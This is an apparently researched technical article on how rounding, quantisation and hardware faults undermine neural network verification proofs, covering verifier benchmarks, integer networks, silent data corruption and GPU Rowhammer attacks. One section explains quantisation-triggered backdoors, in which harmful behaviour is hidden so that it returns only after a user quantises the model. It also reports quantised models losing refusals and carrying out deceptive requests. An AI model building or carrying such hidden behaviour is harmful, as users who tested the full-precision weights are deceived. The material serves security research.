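| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, the tools answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, so more than a fifth of their definite answers were wrong. Most of the mistakes were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time but don't put an unsafe network into use. PeSCo also declared ten faulty programs safe, which is a more serious error.

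Many of the false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, which many activation functions use. The C standard doesn't specify their exact results, so a verifier may have no precise definition of them. When Manino and colleagues supplied source code for these functions from a standard library, CBMC and Pinaka made almost no mistakes on the 180 programs that call them. But the same change led CPAChecker and PeSCo to give mostly wrong answers on those programs.

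Network size is the bigger obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the problems about a single layer, but only 3% of those about small control networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. ESBMC, the most successful tool that gave no wrong answers, solved 16 of 108 problems about one family of networks with two hidden layers. Ten of those 16 involved the smallest networks, which have four neurons per layer. For networks with wider layers, ESBMC found some counterexamples but proved no properties.

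Results have improved unevenly since then. An earlier version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong answers. The 2025 version answered 231 problems correctly and 10 incorrectly, and the 2026 version answered 114 correctly and none incorrectly. The developers, including Manino and colleagues, traced a surge in mistakes to a programming error that nobody had noticed before the first version of the benchmark came out, so a verifier that models floating-point arithmetic correctly can still give wrong answers because of ordinary bugs.

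### Solvers with outward rounding

Complete verifiers usually rely on commercial solvers that don't track their rounding errors, as the false certificates from MIPVerify showed. FMIPVerify (2024) keeps the solver but gives it constraints that allow for rounding in the network. Its tests used versions of MNIST and Fashion MNIST shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks that Murray puts at about a tenth the size of those in the tables above.

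*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, July 2026) presents JET, which does not use such a solver. JET propagates intervals through the network, both forwards from the inputs and backwards from the property, and rounds every bound outward. If the result is inconclusive, it splits the input region in two and tries again on each half. It also runs the network at the midpoint of each piece to check whether that point is a counterexample.

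Tsao and Talbot tested JET on nine small problems from SAT-ReLU, a competition benchmark in which each network encodes a logic puzzle and a counterexample corresponds to a solution of the puzzle. In the construction that Manino and colleagues describe for such networks, the outputs at a solution reach the required values with no margin, so a verifier with a small numerical error can easily miss the solution.

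JET found counterexamples in two of the nine problems and ran out of time on the other seven, so it proved no network safe. Two better-known verifiers, the widely used αβ-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT, wrongly declared networks safe on those same two problems when their usual search for adversarial examples was turned off. PyRAT rounds outward on a CPU, but its GPU library offers no control over rounding. The CPU version gave no wrong answers but solved only one of the nine problems in the five minutes allowed. Tsao and Talbot attribute the mistakes to rounding, though they didn't rule out other bugs.

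Outward rounding is slow and produces wide intervals on today's networks, but the wide intervals aren't inherent to floating-point networks. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* that for any robust classifier that works on floating-point numbers, there is a floating-point network that gives identical answers and can be proved robust by interval propagation. The network doesn't need an activation function, because rounding provides the nonlinearity. In exact arithmetic, a network without an activation function can compute only linear functions plus a constant.

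The theorem shows that such a network exists but doesn't provide a practical way to train one. Hwang and colleagues note that the best provably robust networks reach less than 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with over 99% for ordinary ones. The theorem also assumes left-to-right addition, so it gives no guarantee on a machine that adds in another order.

### The assumptions that remain

All of these methods depend on a description of the machine's arithmetic, and the machine may not match it. Murray's theory assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest floating-point number and keeps very small results. When Murray tested TensorFlow, a common machine learning framework, its float32 operations replaced results below about 10^-38 with zero. Murray therefore ran the experiments with a simpler program that performs one operation at a time on a CPU. An extension of the theory covers machines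 that discard small results and barely changes the float32 bounds, but Murray hasn't yet checked it in Rocq.

The order-independent bound assumes that the machine adds up the neuron's own products in some order. Winograd convolution instead calculates products from sums and differences of pixels, so the bound doesn't cover it. Murray's proof also requires an activation function that adds no rounding error, which is true of ReLU but not of the smooth functions in many newer networks. Batch normalisation and connections that skip layers would each need an extra term.

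Many processors can fuse a multiplication and an addition, rounding once at the end instead of after each operation. An error bound that allows for two roundings still holds, but a software verifier that modelled the operations separately has analysed different bits from those the machine computes. The compiler often decides whether to fuse the operations, so a proof about C code also depends on the compiler preserving the arithmetic. The backdoors that an unmodified compiler activated show that compilers don't always preserve it.

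### The distance to language models

The largest network in Murray's tests, the widest one for HIGGS, has about 4.2 million weights. A small language model has 8 billion, nearly 2,000 times as many. Language models also use softmax, normalisation and attention, which the theory doesn't cover. Researchers have extended Lipschitz certification to networks with billions of parameters, but only by assuming exact arithmetic.

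Low precision is a further obstacle. In bfloat16, nu reaches 1 for a sum of only 256 products, and language models add up thousands. But GPUs usually keep their running totals in float32. For 4,096 products, g would then be about 0.024%, plus one bfloat16 rounding of up to 0.4% when the GPU stores the result. Murray suggests modelling this mixed arithmetic next, and an error analysis for it already exists. The errors would still compound over dozens of layers.

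Cooper and colleagues found that the top two logits were less than 0.1 apart at about 1% of positions. Even a very tight bound, proving that no logit deviates by more than 0.05, would therefore leave about ten tokens unproved in a 1,000-token answer.

Methods for larger models therefore make a weaker claim. *TAO* (2025) checks the result of one run on one input instead of proving a property of a whole region of inputs. It accepts an operation's result if it falls within a tolerance that combines worst-case IEEE 754 bounds with much tighter limits based on measured errors. The measured limits make the check useful for real workloads, but they don't rule out errors larger than those observed so far.

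## Low-precision formats and quantised copies

To save memory and time, engineers quantise many deployed models to fewer bits per number than float32 or even bfloat16 uses, often 8 or 4. Quantisation changes a network far more than ordinary rounding does. It can also replace floating-point sums with integer sums, which a verifier can model exactly.

### From a real weight to a small integer

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, describe the scheme used in PyTorch. A real number γ becomes the integer

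q = round(γ/s + z),

and q then stands for the real number s(q − z). The scale s is the distance between neighbouring values, and the zero point z is the integer that stands for 0. If q doesn't fit in the available bits, the program uses the nearest integer that does.

Suppose a group of weights has a largest value of 0.889 and also contains a weight of 0.3. With a zero point of 0, the two common widths treat that weight as follows:

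| Width | Integers used | Scale | Integer stored for 0.3 | Value it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | −127 to 127 | 0.007 | 43 | 0.301 |
| 4 bits | −7 to 7 | 0.127 | 2 | 0.254 |

Activations, the values that pass between layers, often need a different zero point. With a scale of 0.02 and a zero point of 50, the integers from 0 to 255 cover the range from −1 to 4.1. An activation of 0.7 becomes 85. An activation of 5 would need the integer 300, so the program clips it to 255, which represents 4.1. The error from clipping has no upper limit, unlike the error from rounding, which is at most half the scale.

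Low-precision floating-point formats also use scales. A common 8-bit format (FP8) has four exponent bits and three fraction bits. The usual 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so a block of numbers shares a scale that brings them into this range. The microscaling formats use a power of two as the scale for each block of 32 numbers, while Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each block's scale in FP8. With a shared scale of 1/8, the weight 0.3 becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2 and is read back as 0.25. One unusually large weight makes the scale larger for its whole block, so the other weights lose precision.

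### Quantised storage and integer computation

A quantised model may still do most of its arithmetic in floating point.

| Arrangement | Products and sums | Scaling and activation functions |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised storage | Floating point | Floating point |
| Integer products | Integers | Floating point |
| Integers throughout | Integers | Integers |

With quantised storage, the program converts each weight back to floating point before using it. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) assumes this arrangement. A verifier can treat the converted weights as the weights of a new idealised network, but still has to bound the rounding error and allow for the order of addition.

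Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, study networks that use only integers, which suits small processors without floating-point hardware. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the products. It then shifts the total right by F bits, which divides it by 2^F and discards the fraction. Finally, it adds the bias and limits the result to a fixed range.

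### Why a proof about the original does not transfer

The quantised copy has different weights and often extra rounding steps, so it is a different function from the original. A certificate for the original still helps if its margin exceeds twice the deviation, but the deviation can be large. For a neuron with 784 inputs between 0 and 1 and the 8-bit weights above, each weight can be off by 0.0035, so the total can be off by 2.7. The float32 rounding error for the same neuron is at most about 0.03. Errors in the weights usually cancel to some extent, but a proof must cover the case where they don't. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses this error using abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes interval propagation.

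Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, give a small example of a proof that fails after quantisation. The output of their floating-point network is at least 2.09375 for every input in a given region. After conversion to numbers with four fractional bits, the smallest output is 2.0625, because 2.09375 lies halfway between two multiples of 1/16 and the conversion rounds down.

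Adding bits to a quantised copy does not always bring its behaviour closer to the original's. The number 5/16 rounds up to 1/2 with one fractional bit, down to 1/4 with two and up to 3/8 with three. Giacobbe and colleagues built a six-neuron network that is robust on a particular input with one or three fractional bits but vulnerable with two.

They found the same effect in an MNIST classifier with 890 neurons. For 244 test images, they compared the quantised network's true robustness with a proof or counterexample for the real-valued network. The perturbations changed each pixel by at most one or two of its 256 brightness levels.

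| Bits | Accuracy | Original robust, copy vulnerable | Original vulnerable, copy robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 73.4% | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 91.8% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 92.2% | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 95.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The overall error shrinks with more bits, but some individual images were robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10. Each figure in the last two rows is based on a single image, so those rows give little evidence of the exact rate at higher precision.

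Quantisation can also change a network's fairness with little effect on its accuracy. Giacobbe and colleagues trained a network to predict students' maths scores and computed the largest possible difference between the predicted scores of two students who differ only in gender. This difference was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits, while the average prediction error stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points.

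### Safety behaviour after quantisation

Language models usually have no proof to transfer to a quantised copy, but developers do run safety tests, and it is unclear whether those results carry over. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) measured how often five models refused harmful medical requests at three levels of precision. In float16 the rates ranged from 10.2% to 74.9%, so the choice of model mattered more than quantisation. Two models still lost a substantial share of their refusals with 4-bit integers. Meditron-7B, which already had the lowest rate, fell from 10.2% to 7.3%. Qwen2.5-7B best kept its accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions, but that did not predict how well it kept its refusals.

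*Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that a 4-bit model carried out deceptive and unsafe requests that its bfloat16 original had refused. Instruction-following, refusal and willingness to deceive changed independently, so testing one does not show how the others changed.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews earlier findings that quantisation can also make a model refuse more often. An average refusal rate can therefore hide changes in both directions. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) avoids this problem by checking whether each prompt flips from refusal to compliance. It quantises the intermediate values that a model stores for later tokens, which an engineer can do without changing the weights.

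Quantisation methods are usually designed to keep the copy's numerical outputs close to the original's. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) argues that this goal does not specifically reward preserving refusals. It also cites a finding that models can recover up to 83% of sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget.

### Models that misbehave only after quantisation

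An attacker can cause such a change on purpose. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) describes models that work normally until the user quantises them, and then become useless or respond to a backdoor trigger. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that the attack also works on language models.

The attack relies on many different weights rounding to the same integer. In the 8-bit example above, every weight between 0.2975 and 0.3045 becomes 43. The attacker starts with a harmful model, then trains the harmful behaviour away at full precision while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same integer. The published model looks harmless and can score well on benchmarks, but anyone who quantises it restores the harmful behaviour. Fewer bits give the attacker more room to change the weights, since at 4 bits the corresponding range is about 18 times as wide, from 0.1905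 to 0.3175.

*Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) develops the method further and targets 8-bit integers and two 4-bit formats. The attacker cannot control the model after uploading it, but can predict how it will be quantised because these common quantisation methods need no data from the user.

The attack needs no suspicious detector neurons, unlike the environment-triggered backdoors of Szász and colleagues. A website that hosts the model receives only the full-precision weights, which the user later quantises on their own machine. A proof that the full-precision model is safe could be correct and still not protect the user, so the user has to test or verify the quantised copy.

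### Inside a matrix unit

GPUs do most low-precision multiplication in matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. A matrix unit multiplies several pairs of numbers at once and adds the products to a running total. Before adding, it aligns every term's binary point with the largest term's. Small terms then extend beyond the accumulator, the register that holds the total, and the unit may cut off the extra bits.

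Suppose the running total is 1, each of four products is 0.75 × 2^-23, and the accumulator keeps 23 fractional bits.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact sum | 1 + 3 × 2^-23 |
| Standard float32 additions, in any order | 1 + 3 × 2^-23 or 1 + 4 × 2^-23 |
| Exact sum, rounded towards zero | 1 + 3 × 2^-23 |
| Each term cut to 23 fractional bits, then added | 1 |

Standard additions cannot produce the last result in any order. Its error is 6 × 2^-24, while the classical bound for five terms allows only about 5 × 2^-24. That bound assumes rounding to the nearest number at every step, and a matrix unit may not round this way, so a verifier that covers every order of addition can still be wrong about it.

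Nvidia's units differ in these details from one generation to the next, and researchers have had to infer them from tests. *Recovering single precision accuracy from Tensor Cores* (2022) described an accumulator that has at least two extra bits and rounds towards zero. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) modelled three generations and concluded that they do not round towards zero when accumulating. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) covered eleven GPUs and found that the V100 cuts off bits outside its accumulator. An earlier attempt to model that GPU gave different results from the hardware for some inputs.

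Valpey and colleagues wrote their model in a form that an automated solver can analyse. They used it to examine two methods for getting float32 accuracy from float16 units, and found that the newer method, though designed to be more accurate, is less accurate for some inputs. A verifier needs this kind of model to bound r(x; E) on a GPU, and the model has to match the GPU's generation.

### A precision mismatch in production

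In August and September 2025, three overlapping bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, and one of them began with mismatched precision. Anthropic's public incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), announced a technical analysis, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, on 17 September.

The affected models ran on TPUs, Google's AI chips. They computed next-token probabilities in bfloat16, but the chips' vector processors work in float32, so by default the compiler converted some operations to float32 to save time. Operations that should have agreed on the most probable token then ran at different precisions and could disagree, and the program sometimes dropped that token.

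For example, if the most likely token has a probability of 0.4008, that probability rounds to about 0.4004 in bfloat16. If one operation finds the maximum in float32 and another keeps only tokens whose bfloat16 probability reaches that maximum, the most likely token is discarded. A large lead over the other tokens doesn't help, because the token's rounded probability is compared with its own more precise value.

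Anthropic noticed the dropped tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. On 26 August 2025, it deployed a rewrite to fix the precision problem, but the rewrite exposed a compiler bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. According to InfoQ (2025), this bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic withdrew the change and switched to an exact method.

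The later failure occurred in the code that chose a token from the model's scores, and a compiler error caused it. The incident shows that a proof about a model's scores is not enough to guarantee its answers, but it doesn't show how ordinary rounding affects those answers.

### Integer sums are exact in any order

Integer addition needs no rounding, so the order of the terms cannot affect the total unless it overflows. In *The Integer Alibi*, Chen (2026) calculates when overflow is impossible. In the 8-bit models Chen tested, no product exceeds 16,256 in magnitude, and a 32-bit total can hold values up to about 2.1 billion. A sum of up to 132,104 products therefore cannot overflow, and the longest sum in these models has 12,288. A GPU can split such a sum in any way and get the same bits. The sum 2^25 + 1 − 2^25, used as a test for the order of addition, cannot detect it in integer arithmetic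 because the total is always 1. Order can still affect the total with some older CPU instructions, which add pairs of products as 16-bit numbers and cap results at the maximum value.

An exact sum does not make the whole model repeatable, because the GPU still multiplies each total by the scales in floating point and rounds the result to bfloat16, and kernels differ in how they do this. When Chen swapped one 8-bit kernel for another in vLLM and changed nothing else, all 64 answers in the largest test changed, even with greedy decoding. Given identical inputs, the two kernels' results never differed by more than one bfloat16 step.

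When Chen rounded the weight scales to powers of two, which normally makes multiplying by them free of rounding error, the kernels agreed exactly in all 196 layers of one model and all 252 of another. Complete answers also matched, in 8 of 8 and 16 of 16 cases. Chen used this change to locate the cause and doesn't present it as a tested remedy. With FP8, where rounding occurs in the sums themselves, the kernels differed more as the sums got longer.

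A model that uses only integers avoids the remaining floating-point steps. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) traces such language models to earlier designs that replaced softmax and normalisation with integer approximations. *Sable* (2026) defines exact integer versions of Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. Every machine that follows the definition must return the same output for a given input and random seed.

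### Verifying an integer network bit for bit

A verifier for an integer network can describe the deployed function exactly. Giacobbe and colleagues do this by writing every multiplication, shift and limit in the network as a formula over bit vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits. A solver then searches for an input that breaks the property. If none exists, the property holds for the integer network itself.

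Exact addition also helps the solver, because the verifier can group the products into a balanced tree without changing the total. The processor adds them one after another. With that sequential layout, the solver Boolector timed out on every network above 6 bits, even with 16 hours per problem. With the balanced layout, it finished in a median of 18 minutes at 6 bits and about 9 hours at 10 bits.

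Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) simplified the formulas further in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* by first using interval propagation to find each neuron's possible range. For example, if a neuron's total can never be negative, the formula doesn't need a case for negative totals. On a 6-bit MNIST network with 52,650 parameters, the median time for solved problems fell from 47 minutes to 5 seconds. When each pixel could change by one level, the new method solved all 99 problems and the old one solved 92. When each pixel could change by four levels, the new method solved 54 of 97 and the old one solved 1.

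Integer programming is an alternative to bit vectors. It describes the network with linear inequalities over whole numbers, but its solvers have no operation for discarding a fraction. Mistry and colleagues express this step with two inequalities. To shift 55 right by two bits, the network divides it by 4 to get 13.75 and keeps 13. The encoding asks for a whole number k with

13.75 − 0.75 ≤ k ≤ 13.75,

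and only 13 qualifies. The constant 0.75 is the largest fraction that division by 4 can leave.

On Henzinger and colleagues' networks, the integer program solved all 800 problems within three minutes each, while the bit-vector method ran out of time on 288, though the two ran on slightly different hardware. The bit-vector method did better on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where it timed out on 5 problems and the fastest version of the integer program timed out on 20.

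The integer program is exact, but its solver, Gurobi, was the source of some of the earlier false certificates. Here it treats any value within 10^-9 of an integer as whole, so a proof from this method is less certain than one would expect from an exact encoding. The description of the network can also contain mistakes. In a worked example, Mistry and colleagues limit 8-bit numbers to between −256 and 255, although their general formula gives the correct range of −128 to 127.

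Both methods assume a simple format in which every scale is a power of two. Huang and colleagues extended integer programming to PyTorch's scheme, which allows arbitrary scales and zero points. Before using the solver, they searched for counterexamples and tried to prove the property with intervals, which made verification up to 100 times faster. Their encoding treats the scaling factors as exact real numbers, so on a machine that applies them in floating point, the small differences that Chen measured could still make the deployed network behave differently from the one in the proof.

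### Whether quantisation makes verification harder

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the property can refer to individual bits. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time, and researchers believe some of them are much harder than any problem in NP. The result seemed to explain why verifiers for quantised networks lagged behind those for real-valued ones.

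Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that verifying an already quantised network is NP-complete, even if the property refers to individual bits. Verification is also NP-complete for real-valued networks. The quantised problem is in NP because a proposed counterexample is short and easy to check by running the network on it.

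The problem is PSPACE-hard when its description gives exact weights and separately states the number of bits to use. A seven-digit number can specify a format with a million bits, so an input to the network may be far longer than the description. Even then, the problem remains NP-complete if the property consists only of linear inequalities, as robustness does. Henzinger and colleagues had noted that their bit-level properties go beyond what most users need.

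There is thus no theoretical reason to expect verifying an ordinary 8-bit network to be fundamentally harder than verifying one over real numbers, though it is still slow in the worst case. The largest MNIST networks in Mistry and colleagues' tests have about 270,000 weights, and Huang and colleagues report handling networks more than twice as large as earlier methods could. The integer language models in *Sable* are tens of thousands of times larger. Their arithmetic is fully specified, but exact solvers are still far from being able to prove a property of such a model for a whole region of inputs.

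## Bit flips in memory and errors from defective processors

Even an exact proof about an integer network assumes that memory holds the weights the verifier examined and that the processor executes every operation correctly. Hardware faults can break both assumptions. One wrong bit may have no measurable effect or ruin the network, depending largely on its position.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

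A float32 number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 stored significand bits. The table shows how flipping a single bit changes the weight 0.5.

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest significand bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest significand bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for how flipping an exponent bit changes a number in bfloat16, which has the same eight exponent bits as float32. With these bits numbered from 0 at the low end, flipping bit j multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the highest bit, bit 7, the factor is 2^128. That bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude, which includes nearly all trained weights, so flipping it usually makes a weight enormous. The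 rule does not apply to weights with magnitudes from 1 up to 2, which this flip turns into infinity or an invalid number.

Storing weights as integers limits the damage a bit flip can do. In an 8-bit integer the highest bit counts as −128, so flipping it turns 85 into −43. With the scale of 0.007 from the earlier example, the weight changes from 0.595 to −0.301. A single flip can move an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, which is still 256 times the largest rounding error from quantisation.

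A rounding bound covers neither case. It bounds the rounding error in calculating with the stored weights, so after the flip it still holds, but for a calculation with the wrong weight, −43.

### Processors that compute wrongly without warning

Radiation, ageing and low supply voltage can flip bits at random, as Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) note in *SANAI*. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) adds that radiation may matter more if companies put data centres in space. Servers commonly use error-correcting codes to repair flips in memory. Xia and colleagues point out that a wrong result inside a processor is harder to catch because the fault leaves no lasting trace.

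Some processors also have defects that repeatedly produce wrong results. When the hardware does not report a wrong result, engineers call it silent data corruption. In 2021, Meta and Google published studies of their server fleets that traced such errors to defects in individual devices. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that these devices failed only at certain temperatures or levels of use. A short test can therefore easily miss the defects.

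Both companies later reported the problem in language-model training, which occupies thousands of processors for months. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one per 400 years of GPU time. Google estimated that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. These figures exclude errors that nobody noticed. They are also averages, and a defective processor fails far more often than a healthy one.

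Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn after they failed its tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same language model on both, using a compiler that fixes the order of every operation. All the healthy machines returned identical bits, so any difference within a pair had to come from a hardware error.

In one experiment, the researchers compared the two machines' results after every attention block and every feed-forward block (the ordinary layers of neurons between attention steps), then overwrote the faulty results with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. In another, they corrected the weights only after each training step and measured the error in the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights. The table gives results for five of the machines.

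| Machine | Wrong values in attention, on average | Error of those values at the worst moment, relative to the correct value | Largest error in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.9% | 318 times | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.48% | 1,120 times | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.0016% | 99 times | 3.7% |
| 14 | 6 in 100 billion | 1.1 times | 3.7% |
| 13 | none | none | 0.4% |

Three of the 15 machines made no errors in the block-by-block test, although they had failed the provider's own tests. On the others, errors often came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct results. A machine that passes a check may therefore corrupt a later calculation.

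Over a longer training run, models trained on the faulty machines reached about the same loss (the error that training tries to reduce) as those trained on healthy ones, but their weights drifted towards a different solution. Most models fine-tuned on faulty machines performed normally. On some machines the loss suddenly jumped, and in a few cases this destroyed the model.

The errors with the most lasting effect can be the hardest to see. Xia and colleagues injected faults into two small language models during training, corrupting 100,000 values at a time in 1% of the steps. Faults in most parts of the forward pass caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Faults in the queries and keys, the values that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to, caused a small jump but the largest difference at the end of training. Softmax dampens the immediate effect of such a fault, but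 the model still attends to the wrong tokens and learns from the result.

Corruption during training changes the resulting network but does not invalidate a later proof if the verifier examines the finished weights. Errors on the deployed machine violate the proof's assumptions, and errors on the machine that runs the verifier can too.

Evidence about faults in deployed language models is weaker. Most studies of finished models inject simulated errors, and Ma and colleagues caution that these may differ from errors in production. Their measurements of attention during training are a useful substitute, because a deployed model does the same forward calculations. A processor as bad as machine 11 could miscalculate several percent of the values in an attention block, sometimes by a factor of hundreds, and no realistic margin would cover errors that large.

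### Deliberate bit flips in GPU memory

A memory chip holds each bit as a small electric charge. Rapid, repeated access to one row of cells can drain charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. An attacker who can run a program on the same hardware may therefore be able to corrupt another user's data without permission to change it.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. With error correction turned off, they found only eight flips in the part of the memory they tested. They attacked five image classifiers that stored their weights in float16, where flipping the highest exponent bit can multiply a weight by 65,536. One such flip was enough to lower accuracy by 56% to 80%. Tom's Hardware reported a fall from 80% to 0.1%. Other researchers have found that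 a few chosen flips can also weaken a chatbot's safety training.

Nvidia advised owners to turn on error correction. The usual code adds check bits to each small block of data, so that any two valid blocks differ in at least four bits. What happens after a fault depends on the number of flips in the block:

- After one flip, the original is the only valid block one bit away, so the hardware restores it.
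- After two flips, no valid block is one bit away. The hardware reports an error that it cannot repair.
- After three flips, the data may be one bit away from a different valid block. The hardware then changes that bit as well and treats the wrong data as repaired.

In August 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues showed in *GPUThor* that this protection is not enough. With error correction off, they caused between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four Nvidia workstation cards (the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), compared with 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 attack. With so many flips, some fell in the same 16-byte block. Across the four cards, 387 blocks had two flips and two blocks had three.

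The researchers tested GPUThor with error correction enabled on only one card, the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn on error correction. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* goes beyond the paper's evidence in saying that the attack succeeded on all four cards with it enabled.

On that card they caused about one uncorrectable error per hour, and each one stopped every program on the card until a reset. They also produced an error that the hardware failed to report, and used it to take control of the host computer. Detected errors could have the same result on some systems, because the card keeps running for about 10 milliseconds after it detects an uncorrectable error, and a program can use the corrupted data in that time.

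The evidence differs between types of memory:

| Memory | Evidence of Rowhammer on GPUs |
|---|---|
| GDDR6 on the four workstation cards | Flips on every card |
| GDDR6 on newer cards (Nvidia's Ada generation) | No flips with GPUThor; another team reports a successful attack |
| GDDR6X | No flips with GPUThor |
| HBM2 | No flips with GPUThor on the one card tested |
| HBM3, HBM3e and GDDR7 | Not tested with GPUThor |

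HBM is the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100, so these attacks do not show that the largest language models are vulnerable. The absence of flips is weak evidence of safety, because a different attack might succeed where GPUThor failed. Researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech successfully attacked Ada cards, according to TechSpot, and bits in HBM2 chips have flipped in laboratory equipment.

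### Proving that no single altered weight breaks the network

A bit flip changes an integer weight by a limited amount, which a verifier can include in its calculation. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* presents BFAVerifier, a tool that either proves that a network keeps a property despite such flips or finds a flip that violates the property.

The attacker in this model changes up to m parameters (weights or biases) and flips up to n bits in each. The property must hold for every such change and for every input in the region. Verifying each altered network separately soon becomes impractical. A network with 109,700 eight-bit parameters has 877,600 versions with one flipped bit and about 18 million with up to four flips in one parameter. If the attacker can flip one bit in each of two parameters, there are about 385 billion versions.

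The paper illustrates the problem using a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two classes and 4-bit weights. For the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons output 0 and 1. Class 1 scores 0. The score of class 2 is the second hidden value times a weight, which is stored as −1 with a scale of 1/7. Class 2 therefore scores −0.143, and class 1 has the higher score. The table shows the effect of flipping one bit of this weight.

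| Stored bits | Integer | Weight, and score of class 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 (original) | −1 | −0.143 | Class 1 |
| 1110 | −2 | −0.286 | Class 1 |
| 1101 | −3 | −0.429 | Class 1 |
| 1011 | −5 | −0.714 | Class 1 |
| 0111 | 7 | 1 | Class 2 |

BFAVerifier treats the altered weight as an interval instead of trying each flip. It handles positive and negative values separately because an interval that spans zero gives looser bounds. Here the negative values, including the original, range from −0.714 to −0.143.

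If both inputs vary between 0.9 and 1.1, the first hidden neuron still returns 0, and the second, which computes 0.3·x1 + 0.7·x2, returns a value between 0.9 and 1.1. Multiplying this interval by the weight's interval puts the score of class 2 between −0.786 and −0.129, which is below 0. This one calculation covers three flips and every input in the region. The remaining flip gives a weight of 1 and a score of at least 0.9, so it changes the class.

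For a full network, the procedure has four steps:

1. For each parameter, find the intervals that contain every value it could have after up to n flips.
2. Propagate bounds through the network with that parameter as an interval and all the others fixed. BFAVerifier extends the same family of linear bounds that ERAN uses.
3. If the result is inconclusive, split the interval in half and try each half, continuing if necessary down to single values.
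4. Collect the parameters that remain unproved and describe them in one integer program. A yes-or-no variable stands for each possible altered value, and exactly one of these variables must be "yes". The solver then searches for an input and an altered value that together break the property.

The interval steps made verification up to about 30 times faster than checking every altered network separately. For the 8-bit networks, they cut the total from 488 GPU hours to 15. The networks in this comparison had 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons and up to 6 million parameters, but the researchers tested only a random sample of parameters in each layer. They report results for all parameters only for networks with up to 500 hidden neurons.

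The researchers started with 55 cases in which they had already proved a safety property for an intact aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 hidden neurons. They tested each case against an attacker who could flip up to one, two or four bits in a single parameter, giving 165 problems. BFAVerifier found a successful attack in 133 of them, proved safety in 14 and ran out of time on 18. On average, at least 98% of the parameters were safe for every property tested, but a single unsafe parameter is enough for an attack. A proof of safety for the intact network therefore gives little assurance once even one parameter has been altered.

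Allowing one flipped bit in the 8-bit weights and no change to the image, BFAVerifier found an attack in 69 of 120 problems on six small digit classifiers and proved the other 51 safe. Size alone does not explain the difference, although a network with three layers of 50 neurons was safe on all 20 of its images and one with five such layers was vulnerable on all 20.

Two larger classifiers, with 300 and 500 hidden neurons, did better. For unaltered images, BFAVerifier proved 239 of 240 problems safe and found an attack in the other. Problems that also allowed changes to the image were harder. Across all settings, BFAVerifier ran out of time on 88 of the 720 problems for these two networks.

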